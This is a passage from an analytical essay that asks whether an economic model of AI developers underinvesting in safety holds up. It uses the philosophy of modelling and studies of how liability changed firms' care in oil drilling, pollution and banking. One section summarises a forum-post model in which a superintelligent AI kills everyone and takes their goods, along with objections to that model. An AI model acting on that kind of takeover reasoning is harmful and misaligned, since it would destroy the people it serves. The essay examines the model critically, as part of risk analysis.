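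Gilboa and colleagues offer several signs that economists think in cases. A referee may reject a correct proof because its steps are not intuitive, which makes sense if readers compare each step with something familiar. Economists also prefer models with few parts. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, workers get an education to show employers that they are able. A student who knows this model can see why a lawyer new to town might sign a five-year lease when a six-month lease costs the same: the longer lease shows that the lawyer expects enough clients to stay. The student may also see why peacocks carry heavy tails. These resemblances would be harder to spot if Spence had included scholarships and different kinds of college, because a model with more parts can be matched to a situation in more ways. There are 720 ways to match a model with three elements to a situation with ten, but about 1.8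 million if the model has eight.

The evidence for this account is the four theorists' own impressions of their field, and they apply it to only part of economics. The statement that people buy less of a good when its price rises is a rule, and a fairly accurate one except for speculative assets and status goods. The premise that firms respond to the costs they bear looks more like this rule than like Akerlof's story. So the externality argument may combine a rule about firms in general with a case about one imaginary developer.

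### From the checkerboard to Cleveland

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden asks how a theorist who has proved something about an imaginary world can make claims about the real one. One of his examples is a model by Thomas Schelling. Readers scatter pennies and dimes over a grid of 64 squares, leave some squares empty, and move any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind. Even if each coin needs only a third of its neighbours to match, the coins soon form sharply separate areas. Schelling used the model to suggest that American cities could be segregated even if most people had only mild preferences about their neighbours.

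The proof covers only coins on a board. We could write every assumption into the conclusion and say that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in two colours and so on, their cities would be segregated. Sugden points out that this is a theorem and not a claim about any city. If we drop the assumptions from the conclusion, it becomes a claim about cities, but the proof no longer supports it.

Sugden argues that only induction can fill the gap between a model and the real world. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, and is in effect using the other cities as models. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like that of Schelling's checkerboard model. If we can learn about Cleveland from real cities, he thinks, we can also learn about it from imaginary ones, as long as they are credible.

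He calls a model credible in the way readers call a novel realistic when its events never happened but could have, and its characters behave consistently. The model's assumptions must also fit what we know about causes in the real world. It is easy to believe that the developer in the safety model pays more attention to its own losses than to other people's, but harder to believe that it knows exactly how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, since nobody has measured this.

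Sugden does not accept correct mathematics as a sufficient defense of a model. The same four theorists later compared his credible worlds to models that economists build only to show that standard assumptions are consistent with some awkward fact. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, rejected the comparison. He said theorists act in bad faith when they present a model as an explanation, call it a mere exercise when a well-informed audience objects, and then call it an explanation again in front of the next audience. An advocate who tells legislators that the safety model explains what AI companies do should likewise be ready to defend its assumptions to an economist who doubts them.

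### What lets a result leave the model?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright wants more than credibility from a model. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she compares economic models to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo made his plane as smooth as he could to see what gravity does when friction doesn't interfere, so it would be silly to complain that real slopes are rough. Other unrealistic assumptions can be thoroughly misleading, and economists may find them hard to avoid.

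The checkerboard is a doubtful case. Galileo removed friction from a slope, but as Sugden notes, it is hard to see how removing things from a real city such as Norwich could leave a checkerboard. Schelling made the board up, which Sugden thinks is harmless if other layouts give the same result.

A second difficulty is working out what a model's lesson is. Cartwright (2010), in *Models*, argues that models are more like parables than fables. A fable usually states its moral, but a parable has to be interpreted from outside. In one of her examples, from the Gospel of Matthew, a householder pays a penny to labourers who worked all day and a penny to those who started an hour before the end. The lesson could be about wages, generosity or salvation, and the story alone doesn't settle which. We could take several lessons from the safety model: that AI developers spend too little on safety, that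 they take too much risk, or that people neglect harm to others. These lessons are different, and we can't tell from the algebra which one to apply to OpenAI.

Cartwright thinks that taking a result from one setting to another often depends on assuming that a cause makes the same contribution wherever it operates, as Mill's tendencies do. She calls a cause's power to do this a capacity, and thinks that establishing one takes "a great deal of highly varied independent evidence". In the safety model, the capacity would be the power of a cost to make whoever bears it try to avoid it. The evidence would come from fuel prices, wages, parking fines and many other things unrelated to disasters, so on her account, as on Mill's, the histories of pollution and banking are not essential.

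### How closely must a developer resemble the model?

The developer in the safety model differs from real ones in at least six ways. The table shows what happens to the proof when we change each assumption in turn, using figures from the worked example where they matter.

| In the model | In reality | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One person sets one safety budget | Managers, directors and investors share the decision | Depends on how they settle disagreements |
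| Every catastrophe costs the same | Catastrophes vary in size | Same, with average losses in place of L and D |
| The developer weighs a risk by its expected loss | Directors may exaggerate or ignore small chances | Same, unless they exaggerate the risk at least 20-fold |
| Safety spending only reduces risk | It may also delay a product | Can reverse if the delay costs outsiders enough |
| Only this developer's system is dangerous | Rivals' systems are dangerous too | Spending more may increase the total risk |
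| The developer decides once | Developers decide repeatedly and learn | Needs a new model |

Take the delay first. Suppose each dollar of safety work postpones a useful product and so costs outsiders c dollars in benefits. The developer still minimises s + p(s)L, but society now minimises s + cs + p(s)D. Society's best spending becomes

s = ln(k × p₀ × D / (1 + c)) / k.

If c is 1, the best amount for society falls from $13.4 billion to $12 billion, and the developer's $7.4 billion is still too little. If c is 19, the best amount is also $7.4 billion, so there is no shortfall. If c is above 19, the developer spends too much on safety. Someone who thinks the model neglects the benefits of AI can therefore calculate how large those benefits would have to be to change the conclusion.

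Adding a rival changes the result in a different way, because spending more on safety can then raise the total risk. Suppose only the first system finished can cause a catastrophe, and a careless rival's system would have a 5% chance of causing one. A developer that spends $7.4 billion on safety has an 80% chance of finishing first, so the total risk is about 1.2%. If it spends $13.4 billion, its own system is much safer, but the extra work reduces its chance of finishing first to 60%, and the total risk rises to about 2%.

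If we ignore the prize for winning, the two inequalities still prove that society would never accept a higher total risk than the developer does. The last step of the proof fails, because more spending no longer means less risk. After this change, we can still conclude that developers take too much risk, but not that each of them should spend more.

Economists call this a robustness check. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defend it in a 2010 paper listed on PhilArchive. They think economists refine models mainly to learn how much a result depends on particular assumptions, and that this gives them real knowledge. But Cartwright calls the induction from a few variations to the real world "dicey" and says modellers usually don't vary their assumptions much. She thinks adding more causes to a model can help show whether any result will carry over to the real world, but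 not which one. The example of the careless rival suggests that adding causes can sometimes help show both.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Nobody can do the same with a historical case. Someone who compares AI developers to chemical companies cannot rerun the 1960s with richer victims or better-informed customers. Nor does anyone know all the reasons those companies acted as they did, which might include a tax rule or a stubborn chairman that no historian has noticed. Researchers can look for a second case that differs in one important way, as Card and Krueger did in comparing New Jersey with Pennsylvania, but two cases always differ in other ways too.

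Written assumptions also make mistakes easier to find. Meade was wrong about orchards, but Cheung knew which assumption to check and could check it by talking to beekeepers. A mistaken historical comparison may not give critics anything as specific to check.

A proof shows that the listed assumptions are enough to produce the result, while no historical study can show that a list of causes was enough to produce an event. Within the model, this is a difference of kind, but it becomes one of degree when we apply the model to a real company. The list of assumptions is complete, but Anthropic differs from the imaginary developer in endless ways, and somebody has to judge which of them matter. People think to add a careless rival to the model because they have seen companies race each other, not because of anything in the algebra.

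If Gilboa and colleagues are right about why economists like simple models, adding rivals, delays, a divided board or repeated decisions would bring the model closer to the truth but make it harder to apply.

The model still has an advantage over comparisons with rivers. Someone who thinks AI differs too much from past cases can add the supposed difference to the model and see whether the conclusion changes. This still requires judging similarity, but it divides one vague judgment into several smaller ones, some of which turn out not to affect the conclusion.

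### "Show us your models"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* that in about 20 years of serious discussion of existential risk from artificial general intelligence, "there isn't a single model done". He invited people worried about the risk to publish their models so that others could discuss the assumptions. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* also quotes him as saying that people decide whether they like a model and then test it against data. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) posted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought the worriers were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

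Economists have since published several models of catastrophic risk from AI, including those by Jones and by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. The 2024 forum post *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a direct answer to Cowen, models the behavior of an AI, not of its developer. It starts from a textbook market in which people own goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading begins.

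The author proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is that an AI that takes everything has at least as much of every good as it could get by trading, and in the model having more is never worse. The author admits that adding the option of taking everything "feels almost like cheating", because it is the best choice for most goals once a model allows it.

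The author acknowledges that this proof gives no new reason to think that an AI could kill everyone, and treats this as one of three reasonable objections. The others are that people would choose the AI's goals carefully and that current language models don't pursue fixed goals as the model assumes. In Gilboa and colleagues' terms, these two are judgments about similarity, because they are about how much a real AI would resemble the imaginary trader.

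The model does remove one bad argument, that self-interest alone would make a powerful AI prefer trade to theft. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, suggest that economic theory is useful for exposing weaknesses in arguments as well as for making predictions. The forum author similarly hoped the model would make sceptics say which assumption they rejected.

One reader found an assumption that the author had not discussed among the objections. Nobody in the model produces anything, so the AI loses nothing when everyone else dies. Suppose there are 100 units of goods and the AI owns 10. It gains 90 by killing everyone else. But if trade with living people would earn it 5 extra units a year, a patient AI would be better off after 18 years if it left them alive. The reader suggested adding what other people can produce to the model. The gap was easy to see because the author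 had described the market as one without production, whereas readers might have missed it in an essay about greedy machines.

The externality model's conclusion is also close to its premises, since few people would be surprised that a developer bearing 5% of a loss does too little to prevent it. But unlike the forum model, it also gives results that are harder to guess without the algebra, such as how much larger the gap in risk is than the gap in spending in the worked example.

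The two models also differ in how well they can meet Cowen's demand for data. If the forum model's main prediction came true, nobody would be left to record it. The safety model implies that firms will spend more on preventing harm when they bear more of its cost, and we can check that in any industry where a court or legislature has changed their share.

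## What did firms do in past markets when they bore more or less of the harm?

Courts and legislatures usually apply the same liability rules to all firms and seldom change them for only some, so researchers have few comparable firms that faced different rules. Carney's (1998) review of the research, *Limited Liability*, called the evidence on such rules "extremely limited".

Economists have since found useful exceptions, such as a court ruling that changed the law in some American states but not in others. They mostly study these with difference-in-differences, the method Card and Krueger used for the minimum wage. Suppose accidents fall from 10 a year to 6 among firms that a new law covers, and from 10 to 9 among similar firms it does not cover. Accidents fell by four in the first group and by one in the second, so the law probably prevented about three a year. This estimate is right only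 if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which nobody can observe.

### Drillers who had to buy insurance

An oil company that goes bankrupt may leave wells unsealed. These orphan wells can pollute groundwater, and the state often has to pay to seal them. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy private insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premiums on each driller's finances and safety record.

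Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how drillers responded to the rule. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each driller had to comply only when its yearly licence came up for renewal during the next twelve months. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could measure the effect on production by comparing, in the same month, drillers that already had to carry insurance with drillers that did not yet.

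Many small drillers left the industry instead of buying insurance. The table shows the share of drillers that left each year, by firm size.

| Size of driller (approximate yearly revenue) | Average year, 1998–2001 | Year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth (up to $27,000) | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth (up to $86,000) | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth (up to $251,000) | 7.7% | 13.5% |
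| Fourth fifth (up to $1.05 million) | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth (more than $1.05 million) | 5.6% | 7.1% |

The smallest 80% of drillers also produced about 5% less oil and gas once the rule applied to them. In other years, licence renewal had no measurable effect on their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

The harm fell by much more than 5%. According to Boomhower's online appendix, drillers leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smaller firms. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69%.

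Among the largest fifth of drillers, neither violations nor orphan wells clearly changed. The judgment-proof theory predicts this difference from smaller drillers. A large driller could already pay for the damage it was likely to cause, so compulsory insurance barely changed what it stood to lose.

The main weakness is that the environmental figures mostly compare Texas before the law with Texas after it, so some other change could explain part of the improvement. Boomhower checked the other rules the regulator introduced around then and found them mainly procedural. He also compared Texas drillers with those in neighbouring Louisiana. Blowouts in Texas fell by 51% relative to Louisiana, but the Louisiana data are noisy, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to more than 90%.

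The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in violations and blowouts to the insurance requirement. Boomhower measures the fall from when the law passed, nine months before any driller needed insurance. Drillers may have been cleaning up their records to get cheaper premiums, or something else may have changed in 2001.

Some of the fall in harm in Texas came from the drillers with the worst records leaving, rather than from firms drilling more carefully. The Texas figures combine these two effects, but the externality argument about AI is mainly about how much care firms take.

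Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. The wells produce similar amounts after the transfer, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. This is consistent with sellers moving liabilities to firms that could not pay them, although the wells that change hands may also differ from the others in ways that make plugging less urgent.

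### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' waste

In 1980 the US Congress passed a law, usually known as Superfund, that lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies pay for cleaning up toxic sites. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both went bankrupt and it recovered only a fraction of the money.

If a subsidiary can't pay, the agency may try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, its chances depended on where the polluting plant was. In some regions, the federal appeals courts held a parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In the others, the parent had to pay only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. That year, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so normal supervision of a subsidiary, such as appointing its directors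 and approving its budget, no longer made the parent liable.

The ruling gave parent companies more protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two areas between 1994 and 2003, using data on almost 7,000 parent companies. It compares each plant's emissions of each chemical with those of the same parent's plants elsewhere and those of other plants that used the same chemical. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground.

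The subsidiaries took less care, as the theory predicts. They became about 15–17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution. They did not measurably increase production or employment, so the extra waste did not come from making more goods.

The ruling should not have affected plants without a parent company, and they showed no increase in ground pollution. Emissions into air and water did not clearly change either, which makes sense because Superfund enforcement focuses on the ground. A regional boom or a shift in public attitudes would probably have affected those plants and emissions too.

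Akey and Appel also found that the whole increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with poor credit scores. Among publicly listed parents, the increase was about three times as large for those close to financial distress as for the others. A parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary runs out of money, so the average increase of 5–9% across all plants understates the response of the plants that the ruling affected.

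This study has weaknesses too. Companies report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and fines companies for false reports. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the average depends on a minority of plants and on how the calculation handles the zeros. The ruling varied only between a few large court regions, so a regional event that affected subsidiaries but not independent plants could distort the result. Akey and Appel removed each region in turn and still found an increase.

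Theorists also expect firms near bankruptcy to gamble, because creditors bear much of the loss if the gamble fails. The evidence is mixed. Akey and Appel cite three studies that contradict this prediction, including one by Erik Gilje, who found that oil and gas companies chose safer drilling projects as their debts rose. But a preliminary paper by Bellon and Boualam (2024), *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that firms in the same industry pollute more intensively as they approach financial distress. Both findings could be right, because lenders watch where a company drills and a dry well costs money immediately, while a bill for pollution may not arrive for years.

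### DuPont and the chance of being caught

Bankruptcy cannot explain every case of neglect. DuPont, one of the most respected companies in America, could afford to pay for the damage it did with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost it about $1 billion.

Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, read internal documents that DuPont had to disclose in court. They argue that continuing to pollute was rational for the company, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. They concluded from the documents that ignorance, bad luck and poor management could not explain the decision.

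According to a summary of Shapira and Zingales's findings, polluting made financial sense for DuPont as long as the chance of being caught was below 19%. For example, a company that would lose $1 billion if caught and could prevent the harm for $190 million would have the same threshold. If its chance of being caught were 10%, its expected loss would be $100 million, so it would save money by polluting.

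Shavell's model allows for this because it includes the chance that victims sue. Shapira and Zingales add that DuPont controlled most of the information about the pollution, which weakened the pressure from lawsuits, regulators and public opinion. A company that could pay for all the harm it causes may still take too little care if it expects nobody to trace the harm to it.

DuPont is much weaker evidence about firms in general than the Texas drillers are. It is one company, no outside event changed its liability, and researchers chose it because the pollution became a scandal. A company that made the same calculation and decided to install filters would have left no lawsuit and no documents. It is also easier to explain a decision as a rational calculation afterwards than to predict it.

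### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, someone who had paid $100 for a share with a $100 face value could lose that money and owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. But some states gave shareholders ordinary limited liability, so they could lose only what they had paid.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with and without double liability. His results suggest that double liability made banks take fewer risks, but it did not keep them stable during widespread crises. In ordinary times, more banks failed in the states with limited liability, while in crisis years, especially 1930, fewer failed there than in the states with double liability.

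Grossman's comparison uses state averages, and the states differed in their economies and kinds of bank. Legislators may also have chosen stricter rules because their states' banks were shaky, which would make double liability look less effective than it was.

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tried to compare banks that were more alike. They collected records of about 4,200 banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, such as New Jersey, which had limited liability, and New York, which had double liability. They compared banks of similar size and matched areas in the same Federal Reserve district, because regional Federal Reserve banks followed different policies.

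Banks with limited liability got into trouble 29% more often than banks with double liability. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over by another bank, as failing banks often were. The difference remained when Aldunate and colleagues controlled for how nationally regulated banks fared, which had double liability in every state.

Shareholders paid the second $100 only after their bank had failed, so the money could not have kept the bank open. This makes it more likely that double liability worked through the owners' incentives. However, in 1928 the banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than the banks with double liability, so they did not appear to be taking more risks before the Depression. They may have made riskier loans, or gambled after their first losses. Alternatively, their depositors may have been quicker to withdraw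 their money, in which case equally careful banks could have failed at different rates.

*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018), which covers only New York and New Jersey and uses national banks as a comparison, finds no evidence that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. During the Depression, though, depositors were less likely to run on banks with double liability.

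The paper's explanation is that double liability gave shareholders more to lose but also made depositors safer, which gave them less reason to watch their bank. Aldunate and colleagues agree that banks with limited liability lost more deposits, but think this happened because those banks were in worse condition.

Other studies also disagree. Benjamin Esty studied 84 banks in three states and found that those with limited liability held riskier assets. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found the opposite among about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933. Kris Mitchener found no clear relationship in data from American counties. Tyler Goodspeed studied the decades before 1863 and found that banks with limited liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but not in calm years, the opposite of Grossman's pattern.

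The most careful comparison of individual bank failures, by Aldunate and colleagues, supports the theory, but the bank studies as a whole support it less clearly than the pollution studies do. One reason may be that creditors such as depositors can take their money elsewhere if they think a bank's owners have too little at stake, while people who live near an oil well have no similar option.

### Bankers and their wives' property

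In the nineteenth century, a husband's creditors could often seize property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New England states began to pass laws protecting wives' property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks run by these two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. If a manager had married after the law changed, the bank borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans and was slower to admit losses. It also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. These effects were strongest where the law had reduced the manager's liability most.

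The law in this study changed what the person making the decisions could lose, since it put the manager's own household at risk to a different degree, and the manager responded. In Grossman's study, the law changed what shareholders could lose, and many of them had no say in running the bank.

One weakness is that marriage dates are not random. Bankers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway. But the effects were strongest among those who gained the most protection, and age alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

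Limited liability might still be worth having if cautious bankers refuse to finance useful projects. Koudijs and colleagues tested for this with about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census, as they describe in a brief for the Cato Institute. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, which needed a large investment. But it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after a law that changed their liability.

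### Banks that expect a rescue

A bailout moves losses from a bank's owners and creditors to taxpayers. If bankers expect one, they expect to bear less of the cost of failure, and the theory predicts that they will take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard. It is hard to measure because governments rescue banks during crises, when much else is changing, and because researchers can't directly observe what bankers expect.

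*Credit Risk and Systemic Spillovers from an Unexpected Bank Rescue* (Agrawal, 2025) studies a bank rescue that few people expected. On 5 March 2020, India's central bank restricted withdrawals from Yes Bank, a failing private bank, and its share price fell by more than half on the next trading day. Eight days after the restrictions began, a group led by the government-owned State Bank of India rescued the bank without wiping out its shareholders. No government-owned institution had rescued a private Indian bank in this way before. The share price more than doubled in four trading days.

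The rescue gave other private banks a reason to expect the same treatment. Agrawal used government-controlled banks as the comparison group because everyone assumed, even before the rescue, that the government would save them. After the rescue, the share of loans in default rose by about 3 percentage points at private banks relative to government banks, more than 30% of the average level. Private banks with less capital increased their risk the most.

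The private banks also became less alike, since each specialised more in certain borrowers, industries and regions, which should make them less likely to all fail together. But measures based on share prices, such as how far a bank's shares tend to fall when the whole market does, suggest that each bank's contribution to the risk of a general crisis rose by about 23%.

The study's main weakness is that the rescue happened just as the Covid-19 pandemic reached India. Agrawal tested whether loans to the industries worst affected by the pandemic could explain the result and concluded they could not. But the 3-point figure is a difference between two groups, so it would be the same if private banks had not changed and government banks had reduced their bad loans by 3 points. This is a serious possibility because India's government banks started with far more bad loans to clear. Agrawal's data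 on individual loans are more convincing. After the rescue, private banks lent more to risky borrowers than government banks did, even when he compared loans to the same borrower at the same time.

China made the opposite change in 2019. For two decades, the authorities had repaid all creditors of failing banks in full. When they took over Baoshang Bank, a small lender, they announced that creditors who were owed more than 50 million yuan should expect losses. *Let a Small Bank Fail* (Liu, Wang and Zhou, 2024) compared small banks with the large ones that everyone still expected the government to save. Small banks had to pay higher interest and sold less of the debt they tried to issue. Their interest rates also began to reflect how risky each bank was.

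Liu and colleagues conclude that the change discouraged small banks from taking excessive risks, though most of the evidence they describe concerns lenders' behaviour rather than the banks' own precautions. The change was also costly. The Bank of Jinzhou raised 5.8 billion yuan in the 15 days before the announcement and 0.2 billion in the 15 days after. The authorities ended up helping six other small banks.

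If a government refuses to rescue one bank but then has to rescue six, it may not convince bankers for long that it will let them fail. *Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, a study of many countries, reports that the failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 reduced moral hazard only until the damage from the failure became clear. The crisis may have had a more lasting effect on investors' expectations. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that investors considered bailouts of the largest banks less likely after the 2008 crisis than before it.

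The most direct challenge comes from the economic sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes their finding that banks with a bigger government backstop took fewer dangerous risks. This is compatible with economic theory, because a bank that expects to survive expects many more years of profit and so has more to lose by being reckless.

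Another explanation is that governments choose how much protection to offer, and those that offer more may also supervise banks more strictly. Evidence from a sudden change such as the Yes Bank rescue is less affected by this problem, but it comes from one country at an unusual time. The best recent evidence therefore suggests that expected rescues encourage risk-taking, but it is less certain than the evidence that bounded liability encourages pollution.

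### How strongly did firms respond?

In most of these studies, the care firms took rose and fell with the share of the harm they bore. Their responses ranged from 5–9% more waste after *Bestfoods* to 76% fewer orphan wells among small Texas drillers. The size of these responses depended largely on how close the firm was to being unable to pay. Large drillers and solvent subsidiaries hardly responded.

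Few of the firms stopped taking care altogether, even when someone else would pay for the damage. Before the Texas law, about 92% of the drillers that exited the industry left no orphan wells. The developer in the worked example also keeps taking some care.

The bank studies allow a rough check on the size of the model's predicted effect. In the worked example, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to what the decision-maker stands to lose. If double liability doubled the owners' stake, it should have halved the risk, and banks with limited liability should have got into trouble 100% more often than banks with double liability. Aldunate and colleagues found that they did so only 29% more often.

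The two figures are consistent if much of the danger was beyond the bankers' control, like the risk in Jones's model that no spending can remove. Suppose 55 of every 100 troubled banks would have got into trouble however careful they were. Doubling the owners' stake would then halve only the other 45, cutting the total from 100 to 77.5, and 100 is 29% more than 77.5. Other explanations fit too. For example, many shares may have been worth more than their face value, so that double liability less than doubled the owners' stake.

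The studies support the model's prediction about the direction of the effect much better than they support any prediction about its size. Predicting the effect of *Bestfoods* from the Texas figures, or the reverse, would have required knowing how close the firms were to bankruptcy and how much their precautions cost.

### Which markets did economists choose to study?

Economists studied small oil drillers, insolvent subsidiaries and heavily indebted banks because they expected an effect there based on theory. The average response in these studies is therefore probably larger than the average across all markets. Similarly, testing a drug only on the patients most likely to benefit can show whether it works, but not how well it would work for everyone.

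Selective publication may exaggerate the effect further. Suppose researchers studied 200 markets in which liability made no difference. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, about 10 studies would find an effect by chance, and about five of those would find the effect that the theory predicts. If journals published only those five, every published study would support the theory.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Journals and research institutes did publish null and contrary results about bank liability. The better studies also checked plants without parent companies and large drillers, where the theory predicts no effect, and found none. A spurious effect would be unlikely to appear only in the firms where the theory predicts one.

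Legislators often act after an unusually bad period, as Congress did when it passed Superfund after the evacuation of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Accidents tend to become less common after such a period even if nobody does anything, and a before-and-after study can mistake this decline for the effect of the law. *Bestfoods* is less vulnerable to this problem because the Supreme Court was settling a disagreement between lower courts about what the law meant, not reacting to a rise in pollution.

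This matters less for testing whether a cost changes firms' behaviour than for predicting what AI developers will do. For the test, it makes sense to look where the theory predicts the strongest response, because a failure there would be the strongest evidence against it. But to infer from past markets that AI developers will probably neglect safety, we need to know how often firms in general neglect it, and the sample is poor for that purpose.

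A fairer sample would include markets in which outsiders could have suffered harm but little went wrong. Such markets produce few lawsuits, scandals or new laws, so economists have little reason to study them. Cheung examined beekeepers and orchards only because Meade had already made them a textbook example of market failure, and nobody knows in how many other markets people have solved similar problems without economists noticing.

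## Does that record apply to a catastrophe without precedent?

When a Texas driller abandoned a well, the state could pay somebody to seal it, but nobody could undo a million deaths. No court or insurer has handled a claim for an AI catastrophe. Even a perfect sample of past markets would not settle whether AI developers will behave as drillers and bankers did.

### What has to carry over

Philosophers of science call this step extrapolation, which means applying a causal finding from studied cases to a case that may differ from them. Daniel Steel gave an influential account of it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) reviews the book and describes its main example, the poison aflatoxin.

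Aflatoxin comes from mould on food, and experiments showed that it causes liver cancer in several animal species. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers trying to learn whether the animal results applied to humans faced what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. If they had to understand the whole process in humans before relying on the animal experiments, they would no longer need the experiments.

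Steel avoids this problem by comparing the two species only at the points where they are most likely to differ. Comparing one late stage may be enough if every effect of the poison has to pass through it. If exposure changes that stage in humans too, the earlier steps must have occurred, even if nobody has observed them.

The liability studies also describe a chain of causes, in which a law changes what a firm stands to lose, its managers notice and take more precautions, and the precautions reduce the harm. Any effect on care depends on the managers' decisions, so we can apply the finding to AI without having seen a catastrophe, as long as we know whether developers' decisions about safety change with what they stand to lose.

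Steel also proved a theorem about when a causal finding carries over. Suppose a cause raises the chance of an effect in rats, and none of the paths between them lowers that chance. The cause then also raises the chance of the effect in humans, as long as the process is unblocked in at least some of them. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, and the change could be tiny.

The theorem's condition about opposing paths limits how far it applies to liability, because liability also makes a business less profitable. In some cases in Tsoy's model, this reduced safety spending. The pollution studies found that liability increased care overall, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will.

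Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which cases can differ. Firms may differ in their circumstances, such as how much money they have. They may differ in how strongly they respond, so that the same cost influences one firm's managers less than another's. Or the causal chain itself may differ, with a link missing. The first two differences usually change the size of an effect, while a missing link can remove it altogether.

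Khosrowi also argues that Steel's method is weak for predicting the effects of something nobody has tried yet. Free bed nets reduced malaria in some places, for example, but elsewhere people may use them as fishing nets. Until someone hands out nets in a new place, there are no data on how people there will use them. Khosrowi suggests asking them, although he warns that people may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. Similarly, no legislature has made an AI developer bear the full cost of a catastrophe, so there are no data on how a developer would respond.

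According to Russo, Steel conceded that his method is a form of reasoning by analogy. Someone still has to judge which links are likely to break.

### Four ways in which AI is different

**The harm may be irreversible.** This does not change the direction of the effect, because managers can neglect a loss that falls on others whether or not anyone can repair it. But it probably makes the shortfall in prevention larger.

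Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new system is dangerous. A year of testing would show whether it is, but would cost the developer $20 billion in sales. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done $100 billion of damage, testing would save society only $1 billion on average, so releasing the system now would be better for both society and the developer. If the damage were irreversible and reached $16 trillion, testing would save society $160 billion on average, but would save a developer worth $800 billion only $8 billion. Waiting would then be better for society, but the developer would still do better by releasing the system now. Jones cites a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its damage is irreversible.

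**There are no past claims from which to price an unprecedented catastrophe.** Texas insurers could price each driller's risk, but AI developers have to guess the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that guesses still gives less weight to other people's losses than to its own, so its uncertainty mostly affects how much it underinvests. It would overinvest only if it greatly exaggerated the danger.

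Trout expects errors in the other direction. He argues that psychological biases are strongest, and market discipline weakest, for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. If he is right, the effects measured in past markets, where accidents were smaller and more frequent, understate the problem.

**The people who decide may die too.** As an earlier section showed, this narrows the gap between private and social loss without closing it. But the link that economists studied would no longer hold. Liability rules can't influence a developer through a lawsuit that nobody will be alive to bring, and an insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never receive a claim.

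A disrupting factor, in Steel's terms, blocks every path from a cause to its effect. Extinction is a disrupting factor for liability, so the Texas law is no evidence that compulsory insurance would make extinction less likely. The law is still evidence for the underlying premise that firms take less care over losses they do not bear. A tax collected in advance would still work, because the developer would pay it before extinction could happen.

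**A few very large firms, with mixed motives, make the decisions.** The largest Texas drillers hardly responded to the insurance law, but they were worth a lot compared with the damage they could do. A developer worth $800 billion that could cause a $16 trillion catastrophe is more like a driller worth $50,000 that could leave a $1 million clean-up.

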